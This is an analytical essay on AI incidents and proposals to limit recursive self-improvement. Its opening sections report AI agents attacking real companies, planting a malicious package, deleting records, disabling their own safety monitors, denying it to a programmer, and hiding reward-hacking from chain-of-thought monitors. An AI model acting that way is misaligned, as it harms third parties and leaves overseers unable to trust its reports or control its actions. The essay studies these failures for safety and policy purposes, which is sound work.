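On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems during security tests. In September, Anthropic added a fourth case, from January, which it had found only in August. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but an ordinary configuration mistake had left the connection open, so containment failed all at once.

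The models responded differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. An internal research model stopped once it realised its target was real, but it kept attacking in most of Anthropic's reruns.

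In July Anthropic thought that the models had attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation, but by September it had changed its mind. Its researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the systems were real, and the model carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames recklessness and "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing. Its tests before release had not shown that either problem was this severe.

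In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the 30% may not apply to real systems. Biased reasoning has also generally declined across Anthropic's released models.

These results count against a simple claim that control weakens with every model, but one failure can do more damage when the model is more capable. Anthropic had seen milder versions of both faults before 2026, including a model that searched for users' credentials when it shouldn't have. More capable models got much further with the same faults.

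### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

One of OpenAI's main remedies after July was to monitor its agents more closely, but in October it disclosed that some agents had weakened the monitoring. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), an agent that had been instructed not to send messages on the workplace chat app switched off security alerts while fixing a testing system on 3 October. Three days later, another agent removed its monitor while copying code from a different project, then told the programmer that it hadn't. OpenAI had also seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

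OpenAI didn't know whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring. The first case looks like excessive zeal. The false denial is harder to explain that way, though the agent may have lost track of its own changes. Either way, a company with thousands of agents could lose much of its monitoring through routine coding jobs without anyone deciding to remove it. OpenAI did catch these cases and published them within three weeks, whereas it had taken much longer to understand the signs from May.

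### A penalty that hid cheating

Monitoring often relies on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down while working. OpenAI wants to monitor this reasoning wherever its models use tools. It says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. The agents had written openly about their plans to deceive the scorer.

Training can make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence of cheating. In one Google training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26% during training, while terms related to cheating in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of cheating that the reasoning didn't mention rose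 from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the signs in the solutions reflect the true amount of cheating, there were 126 cheats at the end for every 100 at the start. About 11 of the first 100 were silent, compared with about 46 of the later 126, so silent cheating roughly quadrupled. Someone who tracked only the model's own words would have thought that cheating had fallen by more than half.

In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning cheating in the other run. But both training runs were small and neither produced a released model, so the size of the effect could differ elsewhere.

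The claim that small steps allow correction assumes that people can see the errors. Here, a developer who checked the model's reasoning for cheating would have seen an improvement while the problem got worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) cites this result as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning. That rule is sensible, but Google accidentally broke it. OpenAI plans to train its models more actively against deception and cheating, and will have to keep that training from affecting the reasoning its monitors read.

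Reasoning can mislead a monitor even without such a penalty. Anthropic tested new monitors on its incidents and found that those that review reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Other monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught this behaviour.

### Whether faults pass to the next model

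If AI models help build their successors, a fault in one model could spread to later ones. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) tested one way this could happen. They gave a "teacher" model a preference for owls, had it write lists of numbers and trained a "student" model on the lists. The student then named owls as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%, although the lists never mentioned owls. A misaligned teacher could pass on some of its misalignment in the same way, even after the researchers filtered out numbers with sinister associations.

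The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student started from different underlying models. This channel is therefore a greater concern for a developer updating an existing model than for one training a new model from scratch.

One fault in a model can also lead to others. Hubinger (2025) and colleagues at Anthropic and Redwood Research taught a model about ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks where cheating was possible. It learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to cooperate with malicious users, pretend to be aligned and attempt sabotage, including sabotage of the study's own code. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversation but not when it worked as an agent. One remedy the researchers found was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable, which largely stopped the other faults from developing.

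This is a particular worry for AI research because a model that sabotages code could damage the software used to train its successor. But neither experiment followed a fault through several generations of a leading model, each with its own safety training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, but it covers how traits change during training, not how they pass from one model to the next. Anthropic's figures on biased reasoning suggest that later training can reduce a fault.

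In OpenAI's incident, one model could continue another's work without inheriting anything through training. On 19 July, agents running a different model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of the shared service. OpenAI stopped training and using the research model and models derived from it on 25 July, but retiring a model doesn't remove what it has left in other systems.

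### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of "normalisation of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had been damaging rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets since 1981. The design allowed for no such damage, but each time engineers found it, they analysed it, concluded that the amount was tolerable and approved more flights. They came to expect damage that had once surprised them. Vaughan found that the engineers had mostly followed the rules, which is why nobody thought they were being reckless.

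OpenAI's decision on 27 June fits this pattern best. Staff investigated a clear departure from what they intended, understood part of it and let the test continue. Before biased reasoning and recklessness caused serious incidents, Anthropic had also described milder forms of both in its published assessments of earlier models.

Other parts of the record fit poorly. In July OpenAI treated the takeover of its shared service as a security incident and tried to repair it, whereas the shuttle engineers kept flying with the same seals. Only about two months passed between the first message board and the break-in, compared with more than four years of damaged seals. The people who restarted the tests also don't seem to have known everything their colleagues had seen. Another of Vaughan's terms, "structural secrecy", describes OpenAI that summer better. It refers to how organisations divide up information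 so that few people see the whole pattern.

TNW reports another case, from May, in which OpenAI's agents coordinated on a public German wiki. OpenAI disclosed the case later and hasn't said publicly whether the people investigating the July break-in knew about it. To show that deviance had become normal, outsiders would need to know whether staff became more tolerant of it between May and July. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

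### Evidence that correction works

The harms were limited. The agents took four private code repositories and some internal data from Hugging Face, but OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data. According to Greenblatt's summary of METR's investigation (2026), the agents' actions only rarely seemed aimed at deceiving people, as opposed to the scoring program. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases. Both companies published their findings and brought in METR, although neither had to let outsiders read its transcripts.

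The incidents also led to fixes. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. In later tests, giving a model the instructions and software that customers' versions use could make it more than 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an earlier round of fixes, in which OpenAI paused internal access to a model that had failed in unexpected ways, wrote new tests, improved the model's training and restored limited access. OpenAI published it on 20 July, the same day the company found evidence that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

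This is evidence that people can learn from small failures. But Hugging Face announced the July break-in before OpenAI knew about its part in it, and Anthropic found its cases by searching old records. The research systems where these incidents happened also lacked the safeguards that protect customers. AI would help build its successors in those systems, so safer products would do little to reduce the risk from automated research. Work has continued, and by October OpenAI's newer GPT-6 models were editing the company's internal code.

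Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, gives a more worried personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calling the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot that might be the last. The investigation didn't test this prediction about future systems.

### Why counting incidents doesn't give a rate

To calculate how often agents misbehave, researchers need to know how many agents had the opportunity. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. A later search covered 481 million transcripts and found seven runs, or about one in 69 million. The second rate is almost 3,000 times lower because the wider search included far more work in which a break-in was much less likely. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of replications of a single situation, but neither that figure nor the two search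 results give the rate for AI agents in general.

It isn't obvious what counts as one incident. The Hugging Face attack could count as one incident, or as 700 if each agent counts separately. But the agents weren't independent, because they recruited and helped one another.

Better detection can also make misbehavior appear to rise when it is falling. Suppose agents misbehave 1,000 times one year and the company finds 10% of the cases. If they misbehave 500 times the next year and it finds 40%, known cases double from 100 to 200. Published counts can be distorted further because companies choose what to disclose and may look harder for cases after a rival's scandal.

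Signs that control is improving call for the same caution. In the first three incidents, the only Claude model to stop without prompting was the most recent one, but Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes Anthropic's warning that the incidents weren't a controlled comparison. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically. A log would give a useful incident rate only if it also recorded how many agents were running, what they could access and how closely people were monitoring them.

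## Which lines of research people propose to limit

People have proposed limits on AI research for more than 25 years without agreeing what the limits should apply to. Some would restrict certain kinds of knowledge, while others would restrict certain kinds of AI system, the amount of compute, or the use of AI in AI research. These limits would have different drawbacks because each would make different everyday work illegal.

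### Relinquishment, broad and narrow

In April 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in *Wired* magazine. Joy worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, and he counted machines more intelligent than people as part of robotics. Unlike nuclear weapons, the products of these technologies might copy themselves, so one mistake or one malicious person could do enormous damage. Joy concluded that people should give up the most dangerous technologies by limiting their pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge, which he called relinquishment.

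Joy took the treaties on biological and chemical weapons as precedents, and wanted scientists to swear an oath similar to the Hippocratic oath. He accepted that checking compliance would require inspections on an unprecedented scale and some loss of privacy and trade secrecy. But he didn't say which knowledge to give up, so a robotics laboratory that agreed with him wouldn't have known which experiments to cancel.

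The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had alarmed Joy, replied that only narrow relinquishment could work. He argued that the dangerous technologies would come from thousands of small advances with good uses of their own, rather than from separate projects that somebody could cancel, so giving them up would mean giving up nearly all technical progress. He thought only a totalitarian state could enforce that, and that the work would continue in secret among the least responsible people while everyone else lost the knowledge they needed for defence. The narrow rules he supported included guidelines against building tiny machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment.

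Kurzweil thus accepted the first premise of the incremental argument but used it to argue against broad limits. His narrow rule is attractive because people can usually tell whether a machine could copy itself outdoors. He had no equally precise rule for AI. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he wrote that there could be no absolute protection against AI more intelligent than people.

The next attempt came in January 2017, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, held a conference at Asilomar, where biologists had met in 1975. The participants adopted 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of them. The 22nd requires "strict safety and control measures" for AI systems designed to improve or copy themselves recursively in ways that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity. Leading researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI signed the principles.

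That principle doesn't forbid anything or define the measures. It also covers only systems "designed to" improve themselves. A company that handed its research to AI one task at a time, without ever setting out to build such a system, could reasonably say the principle didn't apply.

### Aguirre's limits on a kind of system

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposes limiting a kind of system rather than a kind of knowledge. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the combination of high autonomy (acting independently), high generality (coping with many kinds of task) and high intelligence (doing mental work well), each at or above the level of the most capable people.

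Aguirre calls systems without that combination "Tool AI" and wants people to build more of them. He would accept a program that designs proteins far better than any chemist, because it does only one thing. He would also accept a general assistant if it needed constant human supervision.

Nobody can measure autonomy or generality precisely, so Aguirre proposes that governments cap the compute used to train a model and the compute used to run it. Security features in the chips would help enforce the caps. Developers of systems that combine all three properties would also face strict liability, which means paying for any harm even if they weren't negligent. Makers of more limited systems would get protection from this liability. The most capable systems would need extensive safety guarantees before anyone developed them.

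The cap on running models could limit research automation by stopping a company from running thousands of fast copies of an AI researcher, without anyone having to define self-improvement. But if the cap applies to each system rather than to a company's total, the company could still run many slower copies.

Aguirre's three properties also come in degrees. Agents have become much more autonomous since he wrote, as developers let them work for hours and then days. No single release took them from tools to AGI. His main measures also leave researchers free to find better algorithms, which would let a developer build a more capable model within the same cap.

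### A draft treaty that restricts research

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* includes research clauses because of that gap. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, published the draft in November 2025. It would create a coalition led by the United States and China to prevent superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks.

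The draft measures training in floating-point operations, the basic steps of a computer's arithmetic. It bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither. The upper limit is low enough to rule out training some models that already exist. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times the limit to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about five times the limit. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another with that much compute.

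Article VIII restricts four kinds of research:

- better ways of training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly increase its abilities or greatly reduce the compute it needs
- ways of spreading training across many sites to escape monitoring, or of evading the compute limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- more powerful or more efficient designs for AI chips

An international technical body would classify each restricted activity as either prohibited or controlled, meaning allowed under monitoring. Governments would have to prevent prohibited research and could not fund, host, teach or publish it.

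The first category would affect the leading companies most. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, transcribed a video in which Anthropic tells investors about its "compute multipliers", discoveries that let it train the same model with less compute. A fourfold multiplier cuts the compute needed to a quarter. Anthropic presents these multipliers as a competitive advantage and expects Claude to find them by itself one day. Article VIII would class the search for large multipliers as restricted research, whoever did it.

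Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea", but they defend it by describing three ways continued research would undermine limits on compute.

One is steady progress, which has been cutting the compute needed to reach a given level of ability about threefold a year. The draft lets people keep up to 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. If each chip does about 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them need about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations. After four more years of progress at that rate, the same chips could train an equally capable model in about 18 days. Governments would then have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually home computers.

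Another danger is a sudden jump in progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or nearly two years' progress at once. Inspectors could anticipate steady progress and lower the thresholds in time, but a jump might come without warning.

Finally, all leading AI models depend on deep learning, the training of large neural networks, but researchers might find another approach. It might need so little compute that limits on chips would hardly affect it. Article VIII therefore covers all approaches to AI.

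This reasoning is more persuasive about the direction of the effect than about its size. The threefold rate comes from years when companies spent heavily on research and had more and more compute, which some of the best ideas required. A strict cap on training would therefore slow the search for better algorithms even without a ban on research, though nobody knows by how much.

The draft exempts research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate models and robots built for one task, so long as it doesn't advance general mental abilities. Each country would also set up a secure way for scientists to report restricted discoveries they make by accident. A similar system could have helped the physicists who published the discovery of neptunium in 1940.

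Scher and colleagues wanted their draft to stop AI development before models could automate AI research. In August 2025 they judged that existing models weren't obviously good enough to bring superintelligence much closer just by running, so they concentrated on training. They warned that if models that capable appeared, governments would also have to control how people ran them, which is more intrusive. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that this may have happened within about a year. The models that the draft would leave in use are now much better at research than those it was written for.

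### The calls of 2026 to limit self-improvement

The proposals of 2026 concentrate on AI that improves AI. They are shorter than the draft treaty and far less exact.

In a speech to the UN Human Rights Council on 7 September, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, said that advanced AI could pose an existential risk to humanity. *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose existential risk to humanity* (Katanich, 2026) reports that he called for urgent safeguards, independent checks and agreed limits. In *We must pressure AI companies* (2026), Brakel, the Future of Life Institute's policy director, cites Türk as urging countries to press companies to limit RSI immediately, until researchers have done the work to make it safe.

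On 24 September, during the UN General Assembly, three civil-society groups published AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which 22 organisations had signed by the end of the month. It welcomes a call by heads of government for people to keep control of AI, and asks those leaders to go further and limit RSI "until it can be done safely". The groups object mainly to companies setting, measuring and judging their own limits. They want governments to base a common threshold on the companies' thresholds and have independent experts verify it.

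They also ask for a regulator that would require developers to show that their most capable systems are safe, including systems used only inside the company. Including internal systems is sensible, because a rule that applied only when a company released a model would miss research automation. But the statement doesn't define RSI, and the existing thresholds are an awkward starting point for a definition. Anthropic's threshold, for example, concerns a doubling in the pace of progress, which a company could reach while people still made all the important decisions.

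The Future of Life Institute went further in November, shortly before Anthropic began selling shares to the public. In its *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Aguirre demands that Anthropic stop its drive for RSI immediately and push for a binding law that makes its competitors do the same. He wants Anthropic to stop without waiting for its competitors, whereas Anthropic wants them to stop at the same time.

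The press release promotes *The MisAnthropic Statement*, an open letter whose signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart. The letter accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, but proposes no limit on research. That may be why people with such different views signed it. They include both Nate Soares, who campaigns for a halt to advanced AI, and Guillaume Verdon, who is known for wanting AI to develop faster. The signatures show that many people distrust Anthropic, but we can't infer much from them about how many support a limit on RSI.

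Anthropic said in its June essay that it would expect to slow down or pause temporarily if other developers at or near the frontier did so in a way that everyone could verify. It argued that one laboratory stopping alone would only change who was in the lead. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, quoted by Tom's Hardware, doubted that this was a genuine call to slow down. The condition is hard to meet, and until it is met the company can continue without slowing down. The Future of Life Institute says that in 2026 Anthropic dropped an earlier promise to pause unsafe development, which makes the new offer harder to rely on.

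Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since made the case more strongly. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In November, he set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The fourth, as listed in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (RSI).

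Unlike the proposals above, a speed limit would in principle let companies automate any research task, as long as the results didn't come too quickly. But somebody would have to measure the speed, and METR's estimate for Anthropic varied widely depending on the assumptions. A company accused of exceeding a limit of twice the old pace could plausibly argue that it had hardly sped up.

### The limits Anthropic put on its customers

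In June 2026 Anthropic briefly tried its own research limit. When it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it disclosed that it had made Claude less effective at helping with frontier AI development. According to the passage Willison quotes, the limits covered requests about AI chip design and the systems that train large models. Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of Claude's traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of the organisations that use it.

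The limits were hidden from users. Anthropic would alter a user's instructions, adjust the model's internal activity or slightly retrain it, and the user would receive a worse answer without knowing why. By contrast, users can tell when Claude blocks dangerous requests about biology or hacking. Anthropic's reasons were that recent models could speed up their own development, and that a ban in its terms of service would not stop the people most willing to break it.

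Willison objected to a model that silently corrupts its answers to slow research that conflicts with its maker's goals. Anthropic backed away from the policy after widespread anger among researchers.

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and teacher, objected that Anthropic would go on using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, so the frontier would still advance and Anthropic would gain power over its rivals. He suggested instead that the company with the best model should not use it to develop frontier AI, but everyone else should be able to. He argued that the frontier then couldn't advance "by definition".

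Howard's criticism of the policy is stronger than his alternative, which he doesn't want himself but offered to people who want a slowdown. Under that alternative, the companies behind the leader would use its best model to catch up, and one of them would pass it. The new leader would then have to stop while the others caught up, so the frontier would keep moving.

The episode is useful mainly because it involves the only limit discussed here that a company built into a working product. Anthropic therefore needed a definition of frontier AI development that a computer could apply to individual requests. The definition depended on the subject, such as training systems or chip design, and on who was asking, since Anthropic's own staff were exempt.

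### Five ordinary tasks

Every proposal to limit recursive self-improvement (RSI) needs to define it, and the available definitions differ. Anthropic's covers only fully autonomous development. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* uses the term for an AI that improves its own design, training or code enough to become meaningfully more capable, and then uses the improved version to make further improvements. This definition doesn't require full autonomy, and the institute thinks RSI is already emerging inside frontier companies.

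The table shows whether each proposal would forbid five tasks that an AI agent might do at a company developing a frontier model. The column for Anthropic's withdrawn limits applies only to its customers, and "forbid" there means that Claude would have given worse help.

| Task for the AI | Aguirre | Scher and colleagues | Ban on fully autonomous RSI | Ban on RSI in the broader sense | Anthropic's withdrawn limits |
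|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair training code that keeps crashing | No | No, if the training run is legal | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Rewrite a training method to need a tenth of the compute | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Write and mark practice problems for the next model | No | Only if the method is new | No | Probably | Unclear |
| Run 200 experiments that a researcher has planned | No, within the caps | Yes, if they aim at better general models | No | Probably | Probably |
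| Choose the next experiment | No, but strict liability may apply | Yes, on the same condition | Not by itself | Yes | Probably |

Most of these entries are interpretations, and lawyers could dispute several. Joy's essay doesn't help with any of the five. The 2017 principle wouldn't forbid any of them, and would require controls only if the company had designed the system to improve itself. Türk and the civil-society groups don't define RSI, so their demand could fall in either RSI column.

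Repairs are a large part of AI research. They look harmless, and almost every proposed rule allows them. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude traced the fault to one obscure setting in about two hours, instead of the usual two or three days. The fix didn't improve any method, but it let the research resume sooner. If AI did thousands of such repairs, it could speed up a company a great deal without doing anything that most of the proposals forbid.

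The proposals differ most clearly on rewriting the training method. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would forbid it because of its result, whether a person or an AI does the work, while a limit on RSI in the broader sense would forbid it only when an AI does it. The treaty would be easier to apply in one respect, because inspectors wouldn't have to establish how much of an invention came from a person. But it would also be much broader, since it would ban ordinary human research that companies have done for years.

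The last task is the one people usually have in mind when they talk about losing control of research. But a ban on fully autonomous RSI might never take effect, because a company could hand over all five tasks, one at a time, and stay within the law by keeping an employee to approve each new model. The incremental argument would lead us to expect this kind of failure, where each step is legal and the rule applies only after the last one.

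Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, thinks Anthropic has blurred the distinction to its own advantage. Tom's Hardware reports that he called its essay a "bait and switch" because it showed people coding faster with AI's help rather than a system improving itself. A limit on RSI would forbid nothing that companies do today if the law used Marcus's definition, but it might forbid much of their daily work if the law used the broader one. Governments could therefore sign a promise to "limit RSI" and later find that they had agreed to different things.

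People could avoid defining the tasks by limiting how much compute a company's AI agents use on research. Compute is easier to measure than autonomy, and the limit would restrict companies more as they automated more of their work. Somebody would still have to separate research from other uses, and the two can overlap. An agent that speeds up the software serving a company's customers may also be speeding up the software that trains the next model.

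### Who would decide, and when the limits would end

If nobody can write a complete definition in advance, whoever interprets it has a lot of power. Scher and colleagues give this power to their technical body, which could move research from controlled to prohibited or change the definition altogether. An executive council, whose first members would be the United States and China, would sit above the technical body. Scher and colleagues kept the council small so that it could act quickly, but researchers in other countries would have little say over rules that could end their careers.

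AI Safety Connect and its partners want an independent authority, with scientists and civil society taking part in the negotiations. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects that Amodei's September plan would let the industry regulate itself. When Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably to the plan. Karpf's objection is fair even if all three men are sincere, because a slowdown designed by the leading companies could also protect their lead.

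The conditions for ending the limits are vaguer than the limits. The phrase "until it can be done safely" includes no test of safety and leaves open who must prove it. Aguirre would allow more powerful systems once people had the scientific understanding and the institutions to manage them. He wants humanity as a whole to decide, but his proposal has little detail on how it would do so.

Scher and colleagues are the most specific. They suggest waiting for a mature field of alignment research that has solved problems successfully for years, broad agreement that its methods work, strong protection against misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. This could take decades. Even then, researchers can build a record of success only on the models they have, and methods that worked for decades on weaker models might still fail on stronger ones. The monitored project would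 partly address this by letting people test the methods on slightly more capable systems, a step at a time. But that would restart the process the treaty was meant to stop, though under much better supervision.

### What limits would cost

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Delay matters to him personally because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. On this view, people who stop research are responsible for the deaths it would have prevented. Amodei also warns that if careful developers hold back, authoritarian governments may build the technology first.

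As a rough calculation, suppose advanced AI would prevent 20 million deaths a year, about a third of the world total. A one-year delay would then lead to 20 million more deaths, or 0.25% of a population of eight billion. Counting only people alive today, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.25 percentage points. A 30-year halt would have to reduce that chance by more than 7.5 points. Scher and colleagues say that many experts put the risk at around 10%, in which case the halt would have to remove more than three quarters of it.

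A short pause is therefore justified even if it reduces the risk only modestly, while a halt lasting decades would have to reduce it a great deal. The argument that nobody should accept a 10% risk of extinction is incomplete, because it leaves out how much of that risk a halt would remove. But the figure of 20 million deaths is a high estimate, particularly for the early years, and existing systems and specialised tools would still prevent some of those deaths during a halt. Anyone who also counts future generations will accept a much longer delay.

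Aguirre answers the objection by arguing that specialised tools can deliver most of the benefits. He is partly right, since AlphaFold changed biology without being a general-purpose model. But AlphaFold's second version depends on "attention", the central mechanism of the Transformer, which researchers first developed for translating languages. A ban on better methods for training general-purpose models would therefore sometimes block ideas that specialised tools need. Scher and colleagues hope that the damage outside AI would be negligible, but accept that the restrictions may have to be fairly broad within the field. Their proposed ban on better AI chips would also stop engineers from reducing the electricity that existing AI uses.

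Scientists have their own reasons to object. Article VIII would forbid teaching or publishing prohibited research, and according to the proposal, the penalties may need to be severe. A footnote suggests that countries might consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. As a precedent for secrecy, the proposal cites American law on nuclear weapons, under which some information is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even in private. This rule came before a court in 1979, when a magazine planned to print the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the rule was constitutional. The proposal also mentions that the United States treated encryption as a weapon for export purposes until 1996. Critics could use that example at least as well, because encryption now protects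 ordinary banking and messages.

Kurzweil's fear of a totalitarian state applies here too, since inspectors would interview researchers and keep track of their jobs. Scher and colleagues reply that continuing the research is the greater danger to freedom. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. This is a strong argument for restraining such companies, but it doesn't justify every power in the draft. Scher and colleagues themselves propose shared control, narrow authority and openness as safeguards.

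Supporters of AI safety are divided over the objection that limits could harm safety research. Some methods make AI both safer and more capable. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed how to train AI systems on people's judgements of the systems' behaviour, partly to make the systems do what people want. OpenAI later used this method to turn its language models into ChatGPT, which intensified the commercial race. Under Article VIII, the method might count as a better way of training general-purpose AI. The article's exemptions are for particular applications and don't mention alignment research, so safety researchers would have to show that their work didn't significantly increase what models could do.

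Supporters of a halt can answer that researchers don't need new models every few months. Much of the best evidence on how models learn to cheat, or pass faults to one another, came from experiments on existing ones. A halt would give researchers years to study a model they now have to abandon when its successor arrives. But some faults may appear only in more capable systems.

Safety researchers also want to use AI to help with their research, as Anthropic did in its experiment on supervising stronger models. A ban on AI doing AI research would also rule out this kind of work. Scher and colleagues think relying on such automation would be an irresponsible gamble, because the first models used as researchers may not be good enough to solve the hardest alignment problems, and models that are good enough may be too dangerous to trust with them.

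An exemption for safety research would preserve this work, but it would also give companies a reason to call their projects safety research. That label would be hard to check, as Anthropic's experiment shows, because a better way of supervising strong models is also a better way of training them. Hidden limits would be even worse. A safety researcher who got a poor result from Claude in June 2026 could not tell whether the idea had failed or Anthropic had weakened the model's help.

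## Could limits be agreed and checked?

Even if governments agreed on which AI research to limit, each would want to know whether the others were keeping the agreement. Limits on compute would be the easiest to check, because chips are physical objects that somebody has to make, ship, house and power. Limits on research would be much harder to check, because a research advance can be one person's idea and a few lines of code.

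### What inspectors could see

A few factories make virtually all of the most powerful AI chips, and they depend on a few suppliers of memory and of the machines that print the circuits. In *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) notes that most of the world's AI computing power is also in relatively few large data centres. Outsiders can look for these data centres using satellite images, power infrastructure and chip suppliers' paperwork.

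Small clusters are harder to find. The table gives rough figures for H100 chips, assuming each draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers and cooling. The last column shows how long each cluster would take to perform 10²⁴ operations, the limit for one training run in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

| Chips | Power | American homes using as much electricity | Time for 10²⁴ operations |
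|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 22 kilowatts | 20 | 4 years |
| 260 | 360 kilowatts | 300 | 3 months |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 12,000 | 2.3 days |
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 120,000 | 6 hours |

Inspectors could hardly miss 100,000 chips in one place, but 260 would fit in a large room. Barnett warns that the absolute number of untracked chips could undermine an agreement even if their share of the total stays small. If the world had the equivalent of ten million H100s and inspectors found 99.9% of them, the missing 10,000, used together, could reach the treaty's limit in under three days.

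Research leaves fewer traces, because researchers can often test a better training method on a small model first, using chips that nobody needs permission to own. Permitted work uses the same skills and software, so inspectors would have to find out what people are trying to discover as well as what equipment they have.

Barnett suggests governments could keep track of researchers and interview them regularly. This would fail if the researchers moved to a country that didn't cooperate, or joined a secret state programme. A government without such a programme would also struggle to prove that it didn't have one, because it might have other reasons to keep foreign inspectors out of its military laboratories.

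Limits are easier to check because only a fairly small number of people can advance frontier AI research. If a government recruited many of them for a secret project, others could notice that they had gone quiet, as American physicists did when they stopped publishing on fission. But a company whose AI does the research doesn't need to recruit anyone, so this sign would be missing.

A limit on research by AI could be easier to check than a limit on research by people, because AI systems need chips for as long as they work. Running thousands of them would require data centres that inspectors might already be watching. But inspectors would also have to be able to tell what the models were working on, which would require access to some of a company's most valuable secrets. They would still have to decide whether an AI that repairs training code is doing prohibited research.

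### Registers, hardware, inspectors and whistleblowers

A chip register would record who owns each chip and where it is, starting at the factory. Registering new chips would be fairly easy because so few factories make them. Finding the ones already in use is harder, especially smuggled chips, which have no formal records. Governments that expected a ban might also stockpile chips beforehand. No worldwide register exists, and Barnett is still urging governments to find out what stockpiles there are.

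The United States requires companies to have licences to sell certain advanced chips to China. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department took steps to restrict China's access further, including to overseas data centres where Chinese organisations can rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). American officials use these export controls to stay ahead of China, but a register for a treaty would have to give both sides the same information.

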